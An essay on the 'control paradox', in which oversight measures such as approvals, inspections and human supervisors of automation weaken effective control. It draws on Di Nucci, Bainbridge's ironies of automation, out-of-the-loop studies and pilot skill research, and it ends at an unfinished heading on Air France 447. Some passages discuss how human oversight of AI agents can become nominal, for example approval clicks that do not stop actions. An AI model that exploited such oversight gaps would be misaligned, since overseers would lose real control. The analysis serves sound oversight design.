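# The control paradox: how trying to keep control of delegated work can lose it

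## What is the control paradox?

A control paradox occurs when a measure meant to keep control of delegated work reduces that control. The work may be done by a clerk, a contractor, an autopilot or a computer program, and the measure may be an inspection, a rule, a required approval or a reserved right to make the final decision.

Suppose a manager has two clerks who write about twenty letters a day to customers. She worries about what the clerks promise in the firm's name, so she rules that no letter goes out without her signature. Each letter takes her three minutes to read, which adds up to about an hour a day, and she catches mistakes. The business grows, and soon six clerks are sending her 120 letters a day, which would take six hours to read. She skims them for a few weeks, then starts signing the pile unread on her way home. The clerks know that every letter crosses her desk, so they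 have stopped asking her about doubtful ones beforehand. One evening she signs a letter in which a clerk has promised a refund that the firm cannot afford.

The manager is the principal, the person or body that delegates work and wants to keep control of it. The clerks are her delegates. (Economists call a delegate an "agent", but the word now also refers to AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps of a task by themselves.) Her signature rule is a form of oversight, which means watching delegated work with the power to correct or stop it. At the end of the story she still has nominal control, which is the right to decide, whether or not it affects what happens. A machine operator's stop button can also provide only nominal control. The manager has lost effective control, the ability to make the work turn out as she wants, including when something goes wrong.

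On most days the clerks' letters are fine, so a manager who signs them unread sends out the same post as one who reads them carefully. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It excludes goals that are a foregone conclusion, such as wanting the sun to rise. A run of good letters from good clerks is likewise poor evidence that the manager has control.

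*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses the definition by Sterz and colleagues, who set out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about what is happening), self-control (she can act autonomously and keep her attention on the task) and fitting intentions (she means to do the job). The manager has causal power, since a letter she refuses stays in the office, and she means well. But she no longer knows what the letters contain, and by six in the evening she has no attention left for them. The four conditions are a conceptual proposal, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that they have not been empirically validated as a universal test.

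Similar gaps occur in the oversight of AI systems. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to maintain human control while actually weakening it, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that merely having overseers can create an illusion of control. The problem may be common. Green's 2022 review, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* summarises, compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers, and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them.

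To check for this gap, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends following a proposed action from the approval screen to the lasting change it makes, and seeing what happens when the reviewer rejects it, edits it, cancels it or lets the request time out. If the action goes ahead regardless, the reviewer's click only recorded approval and had no control over the action. The manager's rule would pass this check because her refusal does stop a letter. Detecting her problem would require slipping a bad letter into the pile and seeing whether it reached the customer.

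### The name and its other uses

In *The Control Paradox* (2020), the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci gave this name to a puzzle about technology. People adopt software and robots to improve their control over a task, and then fear that the machines are taking control away from them. He extends the paradox to politics. According to a summary in the online digest The Living Library, voters delegate power to representatives to get better government and come to feel disempowered.

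Fear of losing control is not yet a loss of it, and a control paradox in the strict sense needs the loss.

Other writers use the same name for a different claim, that growing complexity weakens control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, give it three variants. In the first, people who cannot see inside an AI model add tools to monitor and explain it, and the tools become new black boxes. In the second, AI systems connect into networks, and a person who controls one node can find that the autonomous decisions of other nodes work against it. In the third, systems change faster than people review them, as when a pricing program updates its strategy every hour but its managers check it once a day. Only the first is a control paradox as defined here, because the attempt to control the model adds the complexity. The pricing program's managers check it too rarely, so checking even less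 often would not help.

An older use of the term comes from research on privacy. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2012), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein asked 132 students to fill in a questionnaire for a campus networking site. They told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. Students in the first group answered 80.8 per cent of the intrusive questions, against 61.5 per cent in the second, although random selection halved the chance that anyone would see the answers. The researchers suggest that people disclose more when they feel in control of releasing the information, and sometimes end up more exposed as a result. The effect is related, but nobody in the experiment delegates any work, and the experiment varies the feeling of control.

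### A test in three parts

A case counts as a control paradox if it meets three conditions:

1. The principal takes a measure in order to keep control.
2. Effective control falls.
3. The measure caused the fall, so that the principal would have had more control without it or with less of it.

The condition about purpose excludes measures that only look like control. A company may demand a signature so that someone else takes the blame. Liu and Xu mention firms that protect themselves by making users confirm every transaction an AI system recommends. If the confirmation protects the firm, it has served its purpose even when the user reads nothing.

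The causal condition requires a comparison with something that did not happen, which is easy to imagine in the office example. Suppose the manager had asked to see only the letters that promise money, about ten a day. She would have read them in half an hour and stopped the refund. A less extensive measure would have left her with more control, so the case meets the condition.

Many failures of control are not control paradoxes. If the manager reads one letter in fifty and the refund is among the other forty-nine, her control is too weak, but reading fewer letters would weaken it further. If she reads all 120, the post goes out two days late and she accepts the complaints, she has traded speed for control. This becomes a paradox only if the reading also reduces her control, say because six hours of it leave her no time to learn what customers are angry about. If she goes sailing for a month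 and leaves a rubber stamp with the clerks, she has lost control through neglect.

Neglect is the hardest of these to distinguish from the control paradox, because a manager who signs letters unread is also neglecting her job. The difference is the cause. In the control paradox, the manager's own rule produces a pile of letters that nobody could read and gives the clerks a reason to stop bringing her the doubtful ones. In ordinary neglect, as when the manager goes sailing, no such rule is the cause.

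The economist Albert Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, set similar limits on what he called the perverse effect. People who claim this effect are saying that a policy worsens the very thing it was meant to improve, not only that it falls short of its goal or has unexpected drawbacks.

Hirschman studied the rhetoric of people who oppose reforms and showed how often they appeal to the perverse effect. He gave equal weight to the point that such effects probably occur far less often than people claim. In his typical case, a side effect cancels only part of the benefit. Seat belts may make some drivers careless and so cause some accidents, but he thought it quite unlikely that they raise the total number of fatal ones. He had also checked one such claim himself. Most local accounts held that a 1936 Colombian land reform, meant to turn tenants into owners, had only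 led landlords to evict them. When he went through the historical record, he found that the law had accomplished a variety of useful things.

He expected this pattern because policy-making is repetitive, so people notice when a measure backfires and correct it. That is a good argument for starting with the presumption that control helps, but it is weaker where the principal cannot see the loss. The manager cannot see hers, because her signature looks the same on letters she hasn't read as on those she has read carefully, until a bad letter goes out. Control paradoxes should therefore be rare where results are quick and clear, and more likely where control matters only in an occasional emergency.

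### Why the cause is hard to establish

Principals tighten control where trouble has already begun, so tight control and bad results occur together even when the control is helping.

Suppose a bank has ten branches. Five of them write letters with 4 errors per thousand, and head office leaves them alone. At the other five, the rate has risen to 20, so head office sends inspectors, who cut it by 40%, to 12. But anyone who compares the branches at the end of the year will find 12 errors per thousand in the inspected branches and 4 in the others, and could easily conclude that inspection triples errors. Statisticians call the earlier rise in errors a confounder, a third factor that affects both the supposed cause (inspection) and the result (the year-end error rate).

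The way errors are counted adds to the problem, because inspectors find errors that nobody recorded before they came. The bias can also run the other way, since a rich and well-run firm may have both more controls and better results even if the controls contribute nothing.

A simulation by Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows how badly observation can mislead even when the data are perfect. He modelled a simple controller that is designed to hold a quantity P at a target R while a disturbance D changes it. The controller's output O adds to the disturbance, so P = O + D, and the output changes at a rate proportional to the remaining error, k(R − P). Kennaway held the target at zero, let the disturbance vary at random for 1,000 simulated seconds and computed the correlations. The output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance but only 0.002 with the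 controlled quantity, although it acts directly on that quantity and on nothing else.

A heated house behaves the same way. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) retells Friedman's analogy for central banks and the money supply. In it, a working thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel when it is cold outside, which keeps the room at one temperature. A record of fuel use and room temperature therefore shows no relation between them, and someone reading it might conclude that the furnace has no effect and switch it off to save fuel.

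Supervision seldom controls people's work as well as a thermostat controls temperature. It is closer to another system that Kennaway describes, a ball in a bowl with something pushing on it. The slope pulls the ball back, but not all the way to the bottom. The pull and the remaining displacement both grow in proportion to the push, so a strong pull always goes with a large displacement, even though the pull limits the displacement. The bank's figures show the same pattern.

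One solution is to vary the control for reasons unrelated to the trouble. If head office had chosen the five inspected branches by lot, the two groups would have started out roughly alike, apart from chance differences in such a small draw, and the later difference would have been fair evidence of the effect of inspection. Laboratory experiments do this by randomly assigning people to a strict or lenient supervisor. Researchers can also remove the control from a mathematical model and compute what would have followed, though the answer is only as good as the model's assumptions. The story of one firm that had tight controls and failed cannot show on its own whether the controls caused the failure.

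### In what sense it is a paradox

The result is surprising, but it is not a logical contradiction. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine called a paradox that sounds absurd but is true "veridical". This one sounds absurd because someone given an extra power can always decline to use it, so it seems that the power can't leave her worse off. That would be true if everything else stayed the same, but the manager's rule changed how many letters came to her desk, what the clerks told her and how much of her day was left.

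Management scholars often use the word "paradox" differently. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, follows Smith and Lewis in defining it as a tension between interdependent forces that comes back whenever someone resolves it. Delegation to an AI system is one of his examples. Handing over routine tasks frees a person for harder ones but reduces oversight, so the person reclaims control by reviewing at least a sample of the output, and the cycle continues. On that view a paradox can only be managed, but a manager may well be able to end a control paradox by going back to reading ten letters a day.

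There are at least six ways in which control might defeat itself, and several can operate at once:

- Lost skill: people who only supervise stop practising the work, and cannot take it over when they must.
- Lost attention: a person who watches a process that almost never fails stops noticing when it does.
- Lost goodwill: delegates who feel distrusted hold back effort that no rule can extract.
- Lost information: delegates report what the rules ask for, and the principal stops hearing about the rest.
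- Overload: more decisions reach the principal than anyone could consider.
- Added complexity: every check is one more part that can fail, or that makes the whole harder to understand.

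## Does handing over a task mean giving up control of it?

Di Nucci, the philosopher who named the control paradox, thinks that handing over a task usually doesn't mean losing any control of it. A principal who adds checks and approvals usually assumes that it does, and is trying to regain control. *Are drones out of control?* (2016) gives the example of Di Nucci's bicycle, which stood locked in a courtyard while he wrote. He thought he had more control over it than if he had stood guard all day, because the lock did the job better than he could and left him free to work.

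He concludes that delegating control normally increases it, whether the delegate is a person or a machine. His reason is the division of labour. The delegate is better at the task, or becomes better by specialising, and the principal can spend the time on something else. He compares this to what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls choosing not to choose. People often pay an expert to choose for them, which is itself a choice, and end up better off.

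The word "normally" matters because the argument assumes that people delegate to something better at the task than they are. A lock that opens with a ballpoint pen would give the owner less control over his bicycle than keeping it beside his desk. People also sometimes delegate for other reasons. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) themselves mention in *Who's Afraid of Robots?* that a building may get automatic lights because of commercial pressure, even if the lights are no more reliable than people with a switch.

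### Controlling and having control

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio distinguish controlling, which is an activity, from having control, which is a capacity. In their example, a security guard who watches the entrance of a bank all night while robbers break in from underneath is controlling but does not have control. People can also have control without controlling. An adult walking down a pavement has control of her steps without thinking about them, and a good tennis player no longer has to look at the racket. As people master a task, they do less controlling and have more control, which the two philosophers call only superficially paradoxical.

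They apply the same reasoning to machines. The corridor lights in their university department come on automatically when someone walks in. Although nobody operates a switch any more, the department arguably has more control over its electricity use than before, because nobody forgets to turn the lights off.

The department's control of the lights depends, in their view, on whether its members can reverse the decision to install them. If one department meeting introduced the lights and another could remove them, the members have control even without an off switch. If university administrators imposed the lights and the members have no say, they lack control, however much they like the result.

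Controlling armed drones takes more than a meeting. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think that a political leader who approved the use of autonomous drones may be responsible for what they do, but does not control them if there is no way to shut them down. They give no exact rule for when a shut-down button is necessary. Much of the difference is probably in how quickly a mistake must be corrected, since a badly set light wastes a little electricity until the next meeting, while a drone heading for the wrong target has to be stopped within minutes.

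They also describe two situations in which direct, conscious control is preferable. In one, the routine that guides the delegate may conflict with the principal's wider goals. In the other, an outsider may take over the delegate and turn it against the principal. Neither situation is unusual. A salesman on commission may push products that drive customers away, and a hacker may get into a machine. These exceptions narrow the claim a good deal because they cover many of the cases that worry principals.

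An early chapter list for Di Nucci's book *The Control Paradox* distinguishes between delegating, ceding and losing control. In the corridor lights example, the department delegates control when it leaves the switching to a sensor but keeps the power to change the arrangement. It cedes control if it signs that power over to the administrators. It loses control if it believes it can still change the settings, then discovers that only the installer, who has gone out of business, had the password.

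Self-driving cars show that the fear of losing control is sometimes well founded. In 2018 an experimental self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian, the first such death. The safety driver's employer had delegated the driving to software and relied on her to step in, but Nyholm (2022) notes in *A new control problem?* that she seems not to have had enough control to prevent the accident. The accident alone does not meet the three-part test for a control paradox, which would require that her presence made the car harder to control.

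Di Nucci does not defend how the United States has used drones. The Obama administration reported that strikes from 2009 to 2015, including those by manned aircraft, killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians. Other estimates of civilian deaths go up to 800. He assumes that many of these people would have lived if the United States had not had armed drones, because sending soldiers carries political risks that drones avoid. He concludes that drones are a problem because they make killing more acceptable, and that the problem has nothing to do with control. But that conclusion depends on whose control is meant.

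### Who has control, and of what?

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which leaves open who does the work. They distinguish the person or group that sets a goal from the "system" that achieves it, which can include people, machines, rules and incentives. They give four conditions for being in control, and one of their examples, a delivery company, can illustrate all four.

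The company must first be able to set goals and change them. When bad weather closes a road, the company may no longer be able to deliver on time at a reasonable cost, and may have to find other transport, delay the parcels or cancel the delivery. If it cannot revise the plan, it has lost some control even though every driver is still following orders.

The company also needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and looks again. The person or program that makes the decisions must have a good model of what the company is trying to influence. When the delegates are people, much of the intervention is indirect. The company sets routes and schedules and may offer a bonus for meeting a target, but it does not steer the trucks.

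The third condition is enough capacity to deal with disturbances, an idea that Chin and colleagues take from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. A heating system needs enough power for a blizzard. It also needs to measure the temperature often enough, and one that takes a reading once a year will not keep a room comfortable. Liu and Xu describe managers with a milder version of this problem, who check an hourly pricing program once a day and so can only acknowledge what it has already done. Capacity doesn't count if nobody is allowed to use it. A powerful boiler set never to run at full power can still leave the house cold, and knowing a way round a closed road doesn't help a driver if the rules forbid her to take it.

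Finally, the delegates' goals must fit the company's well enough wherever they affect the work. A driver's wish to learn the guitar in his free time makes no difference to the company, but a bonus for each parcel does if it leads him to put off delivering to a remote farm until the next day.

The last two conditions can conflict, because rules that keep delegates in line also tend to limit how they can respond to the unexpected. Chin and colleagues see Di Nucci's control paradox in this conflict. An organisation may have to give up some control at lower levels to achieve its larger goals, and it can lose control of those goals if it needlessly restricts people whose job is to solve complex problems. This version of the paradox goes further than a fear of machines, because the restriction itself causes the loss of control. Their argument is conceptual, however, and showing how often this happens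 would take evidence.

Control in this framework always depends on who has it and at what level. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock into a pen without directing each sheep. Chin and colleagues define a function f(g, s) that returns "yes" if the system s can reliably achieve the goal g. The shepherd controls a goal if the function returns "yes" for some system available to him. The dog is enough for the goal "the flock is in the pen by dusk", but probably not for "this particular ewe walks on the left". The shepherd can control the first goal without controlling the second, even when the second is a step towards the first.

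The questions of who has control, and over what, also complicate Di Nucci's conclusion about drones. A president who can order a strike without risking soldiers has gained control over whom the country attacks. Voters who might have resisted a war because of the casualties may have lost some of their ability to restrain the president. If so, the political problem Di Nucci describes is partly a loss of public control, and asking whether a human operator controls the drone would miss it.

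### Giving up a step to keep the result

Suppose the delivery company has ten drivers and a dispatcher, who plans the order of every driver's stops each morning and has to approve any change. At ten o'clock a bridge closes and all ten drivers call her. She needs 12 minutes to work out each new route, so the last driver waits two hours, the average wait is 66 minutes, and dozens of parcels arrive late.

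The company then changes the rule to let drivers reorder their own stops, as long as every parcel arrives by six. When the bridge closes again, each driver takes five minutes to replan the route. The dispatcher no longer controls the order of stops, so she can't tell a customer where a truck will be at eleven. But the parcels now arrive on time even on bad days, so the company has more control of the result. In Nyholm's terms, its control has become more robust because it survives in a wider range of circumstances.

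The company gains only if it can still find out which parcels arrived and withdraw the drivers' freedom if they misuse it. It also needs drivers who want the parcels to arrive. If they put off deliveries to remote farms, the company, which has already given up control of the steps, loses control of the result too. Some steps also matter in themselves. If a pharmacy needs its insulin by nine, the time of that stop is part of the result, so the dispatcher should keep setting it and leave the rest to the driver.

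*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a similar division of control in work with AI agents. An operator let the agents write the code and do much of the technical review. She still decided what went into the live system and what the agents could store as lasting background for the project. The agents had no access to the live system's data. She did not have to reconstruct every coding decision, but she had to know what each review mechanism had examined and what conclusions its output could support.

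She therefore exchanged one kind of knowledge for another that is not necessarily easier to acquire. A study of one operator can show where she exercised control, but not whether she had more of it than if she had read every line.

### Meaningful human control

The debate about autonomous weapons produced another answer to how much a person must do to be in control. Critics argued that such weapons would make it hard to hold anyone responsible for a death, would violate human dignity and might break international law. The most common response was to demand "meaningful human control", but that phrase alone leaves open what a human has to do. A soldier who presses a button each time a light goes on takes part in every attack, but he may know nothing about the target.

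The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control of an autonomous system. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander attacks a building because enemy soldiers are in it, a weapon that tracks this reason will not fire after the soldiers have left and a family has moved in. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and recognises their moral responsibility for its effects.

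Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. The manager with the pile of letters approves every letter and still fails both. She does not want the firm to make promises it can't afford, but the letters go out whether or not they contain such promises, so they do not track her reason. Her signature makes it easy to trace the refund to her, but she did not know what she was signing.

Tracking is hard when the people involved have conflicting reasons, or when their reasons do not single out one action. Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car wants both to arrive early and to have a smooth ride. The car can respond to both wishes and still have several acceptable ways to take a bend, so it may take one that nobody chose.

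Tracing raises a different problem, because a person can remain responsible for a system after losing control of it. The leader in Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's example approved the drones and may be rightly blamed for what they do, but cannot stop them. An investigator could trace a wrongful death to that leader, who might have fully understood the risks. Tracing the death would help decide who should answer for it, but effective control also requires that someone could have prevented it.

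### Is more control always better?

Nyholm questions whether control is worth having, which the argument so far has assumed. He first breaks control down into at least five dimensions: whether a thing acts in line with a person's values or instructions, how well the person understands it, whether she can monitor it, how precisely and how often she can intervene, and whether she can change or stop it. Someone who fully had all five, in every circumstance, would have as much control as possible. Usually people have some of each, and several people may share them. For example, the company that makes a self-driving car may understand its software, while only the passenger can see the road.

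He then argues that the value of control depends on what one controls. Many philosophers regard self-control as a virtue and perhaps as good in itself. But it is wrong to want complete control over another person. Nyholm thinks it is therefore problematic, at least symbolically, to build robots that look and behave like people and then control them completely. AI systems that are plainly tools do not raise this problem, and controlling an AI system might even be good in itself if it is a form of self-control.

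According to Chin and colleagues, Vacek replied in 2023 that people should want limited yet considerable control over AI. Complete control would defeat the purpose of delegation, since a principal who settles every detail of a task has done most of the work herself. Considerable control over a person need not be wrong. A head teacher may insist that a colleague turns up and teaches the syllabus, but has no say over how that colleague spends the weekend. Vacek's reply weakens the claim that control over something like a person is suspect in itself, but someone still has to decide where the limits lie.

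Di Nucci makes a similar point in a later chapter, *Too Much Control*. He argues that too much control can hinder de-escalation in war and can shift blame and guilt onto patients in healthcare.

These are objections to having control, whereas the control paradox concerns failing to get it. A principal could have complete effective control over a humanlike robot and still face Nyholm's objection. A patient may be blamed for an illness without losing any control over the treatment. Someone who accepts either objection has a reason to want less control, but no reason to think that measures for gaining control don't work.

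### Voters, and the feeling of control

In a representative democracy, voters delegate lawmaking to politicians, who in turn rely on experts. According to the publisher's description of his book, Di Nucci suggests that the resulting lack of direct control may help motivate populism, and that a better understanding of delegation is a possible solution.

Innerarity (2022), in *Controlling the desire for control*, compares people's distrust of machines they cannot understand with their distrust of political institutions that have become too complex for popular rule to seem possible. Populists promise to recover the control supposedly lost along the chain of delegation. Innerarity considers it very reasonable to want both machines and politicians under control. The difficulty is finding a kind of control that preserves the benefits people sought by delegating.

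Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's test for the corridor lights, whether people can reverse the decision, also applies to voters. Elections let voters do this if they are held often enough. Chin and colleagues write that a society might no longer count as democratic if its elections were too far apart, or if it could not remove a leader who threatened its foundations. Where voters can dismiss a government and get different policies from the next one, they have delegated control and kept it. If every government follows the same policies, voters have a real grievance that a better understanding of delegation will not remove.

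Control can also belong to a group whose members each have very little of it. In a country with 40 million voters, one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who feels powerless is roughly right about herself, but the electorate as a whole can still throw out a government. A voter could demand a direct vote on every law, but she would then have the same problem as the manager with her letters, with the final say over more documents than anyone could read.

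Feeling in control and being in control are different. Chin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ellen Skinner, who in 1996 distinguished objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. In a preregistered survey experiment on AI in government, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) found that gains in efficiency raised trust but lowered citizens' subjective sense of control.

The finding supports the psychological half of Di Nucci's puzzle, since people can approve of a delegate's work and still feel less in charge because of it. It does not show that anyone lost effective control. If a tax office starts using AI and settles a claim in two days instead of six weeks, a citizen may feel that humans are no longer handling her claim, even though she has the same right of appeal as before.

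The feeling of control can also be too strong, as it may have been for the students in the experiment by Brandimarte and colleagues, or for the manager signing her letters. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio add the case of priming, in which a cue such as a word influences what people do without their noticing any loss of control. They present this case only conditionally, because other researchers have disputed whether the results of priming experiments can be repeated.

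Researchers therefore cannot measure effective control by asking people how much control they have. In the tax office, they would have to find a sample of wrong decisions from before and after the AI system arrived, and count how many of those decisions citizens managed to get corrected.

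## Why does supervising an automatic system weaken the supervisor?

When a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it often stays on as its supervisor, watching it and stepping in if it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that the supervisor gradually loses the abilities she would need to step in, so keeping a human in reserve is less safe than it looks. The short paper deals mainly with process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, and takes some examples from aircraft cockpits.

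### The tasks left over

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks that a plant's operator is unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to automate him out of his job. One irony is that designers also make errors, which can become a major source of trouble once the plant is running. Another is that the operator is left with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not a person would be good at them. These are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong.

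An operator who takes over from an automatic system needs manual skill, and Bainbridge points out that such skill deteriorates without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. Suppose the temperature of a tank has to be raised from 80 to 90 degrees. An experienced operator gets it there smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots to 94, corrects to 87, and swings around the target for some time. After a long period of watching a computer control the tank, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. If he then takes over and the temperature swings, he can't easily tell whether the tank is faulty or he has misjudged his adjustments. He probably also needs more skill than on an ordinary day, because he takes over only when something is wrong.

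The supervisor also needs to understand the plant well enough to invent a response to a fault he has never seen. People build this knowledge by using it and seeing what happens, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Classroom lessons are a poor substitute for that practice. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

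An operator needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must suddenly take over has no time for this, so he has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge thought it was impossible for a person to monitor an automatic system well. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they are.

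Even an alert operator would often be unable to check the computer's decisions. Its owners installed it because it decides faster than he does and takes more into account. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. The automatic system may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as Kennaway's simulated controller did with disturbances. An operator who watched only the controlled quantity would see nothing wrong until the controller reached its limit.

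Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators get plenty of practice at a plant with frequent alarms but almost none at one that fails every five years.

Lisanne Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, partly because skilled operators know they could take over if they had to.

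Not all the earlier experiments Bainbridge drew on favoured manual control. People controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, probably because the autopilot had freed them to think.

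### Losing track within minutes

A supervisor is no longer part of the loop of sensing, deciding and acting, so researchers call her difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes it as a loss of both manual skill and situation awareness. Situation awareness is knowing what a system is doing now, what that means and what will come next.

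Skill fades over months, but situation awareness can disappear within minutes. A pilot who flew by hand yesterday still has her skill, but after half an hour of talking about her holiday, she may not know how high the aircraft is. She needs time to take in the situation before she acts. Another pilot may have followed every instrument since take-off and know exactly where he is, but if he hasn't flown by hand for a year, more practice would help him.

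Endsley and Kiris studied the faster of these losses in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). They gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a decision, and then made the program fail. People took longer to decide after the failure, and this slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. How much control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. The researchers attributed the loss mainly to people passively taking in what the program had worked out instead of actively working out what to do.

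This would explain why a person can look at the right screen and still lose track. Someone who follows a satnav through a strange town sees every street, but may not be able to find the way back. In an experiment with 30 people, Endsley and Kaber also found that operators recovered less well from an automation failure when they had not been carrying out the task themselves (*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 1999).

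A single experiment of this kind is usually small. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation ("DOA"). The degree is low for a program that only displays information and high for one that chooses and carries out an action. The researchers expected more automation to improve results while it worked and worsen them when it failed. They named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

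For each study, the researchers ranked the degrees of automation and the results, and measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 for routine performance, so more automation generally went with better results. It was −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand. For situation awareness the average was −0.29, but the studies disagreed: awareness fell with more automation in five of the eleven that measured it, rose in two, and was unaffected in four.

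The loss after a breakdown was much more consistent when the more automated system chose the action instead of only analysing information. The average there was −0.90, though at most six studies contributed to it. In a hospital, the first kind of system would pick the treatment, while the second would only suggest a diagnosis. A doctor who still has to pick the treatment must think about the patient. But the meta-analysis used only rankings, so it does not show how large any of these losses were. Most of the participants were also students.

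A weaker supervisor does not always mean less control. Suppose a chemical plant has 1,000 disturbances a year, and operators working by hand mishandle 20 of them. A computer takes over and handles all but five. Operators in good practice would handle four of those five, but the operators are now out of practice and handle only two. The plant loses control three times a year instead of 20, so its owner has more control even though the supervisors have become worse at their job. This would become a control paradox if 19 of the 20 failures under manual control had only spoiled a batch and one had caused an explosion, while all three failures under the computer caused explosions.

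### Do experts lose track too?

Licensed nuclear operators may respond to automation differently from students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed crews on realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with varying degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose as automation increased, and they did not handle failures any worse.

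Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The automation was a computerised guide to the plant's procedures, and it never failed. The failures were in the plant, for example a valve that did not close. A working guide may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but that is little evidence of how the crew would cope if the guide gave them a wrong step. The experimenters measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

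The objection about the guide is strong because the out-of-the-loop problem concerns what happens when the thing people rely on breaks down. But Wickens and colleagues also concede that their meta-analysis had few studies of real operators in complex settings, and leave open how far the effect applies there. The loss of awareness is therefore well supported in simple laboratory tasks but less certain among trained crews.

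How much supervising weakens the supervisor also depends on what she does with the attention the task no longer needs. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of research on driving, found that drivers who turned to something else had less situation awareness than they did when driving manually. Turning to something else is easier in a highly automated car, because the driver no longer has to watch the road as she would with cruise control alone.

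### Which skills do pilots keep?

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examines how years of automation affect pilots' flying skills. The researchers tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted significant errors. About every two minutes, they also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

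The pilots' basic hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls switched off. Yet when they flew arrivals without these aids, they strayed off course in only one of 48 tests. They missed their assigned speed in 15 per cent of tests, compared with 8 per cent when the autopilot was flying, a difference too small to rule out chance. They did have some trouble in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing.

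The pilots did worse when they had to think through the flight without the computer. All had learnt to navigate using radio beacons, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune the equipment and find the beacon, but they then had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Six of the 16 failed to fly the correct heading after breaking off the landing, three descended below the permitted minimum height, and only one completed the exercise without any of the errors the researchers counted.

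Casner and colleagues then introduced faults in the instruments and secretly disabled the system that would have warned of them. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned height. In the hardest test, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, which means the wings are close to losing lift. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots solved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the others had between four and 13.

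A 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found a similar pattern. Pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and recognise abnormal situations. So Bainbridge was probably too pessimistic about well-learned manual skills, at least in flying, but her concern about knowledge is better supported.

Supervising an autopilot may weaken pilots' skills partly because their minds wander. The pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time on autopilot, but only 7 per cent of the time when flying without aids. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills by following what the computer is doing. On that view, repeated inattention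 leads to a loss of skill. But the correlations come from 16 volunteers, and pilots who were less able to begin with may also daydream more. The study also can't show how much skill each pilot had lost, because it had no test of the same pilots from years earlier.

### Air France flight 447

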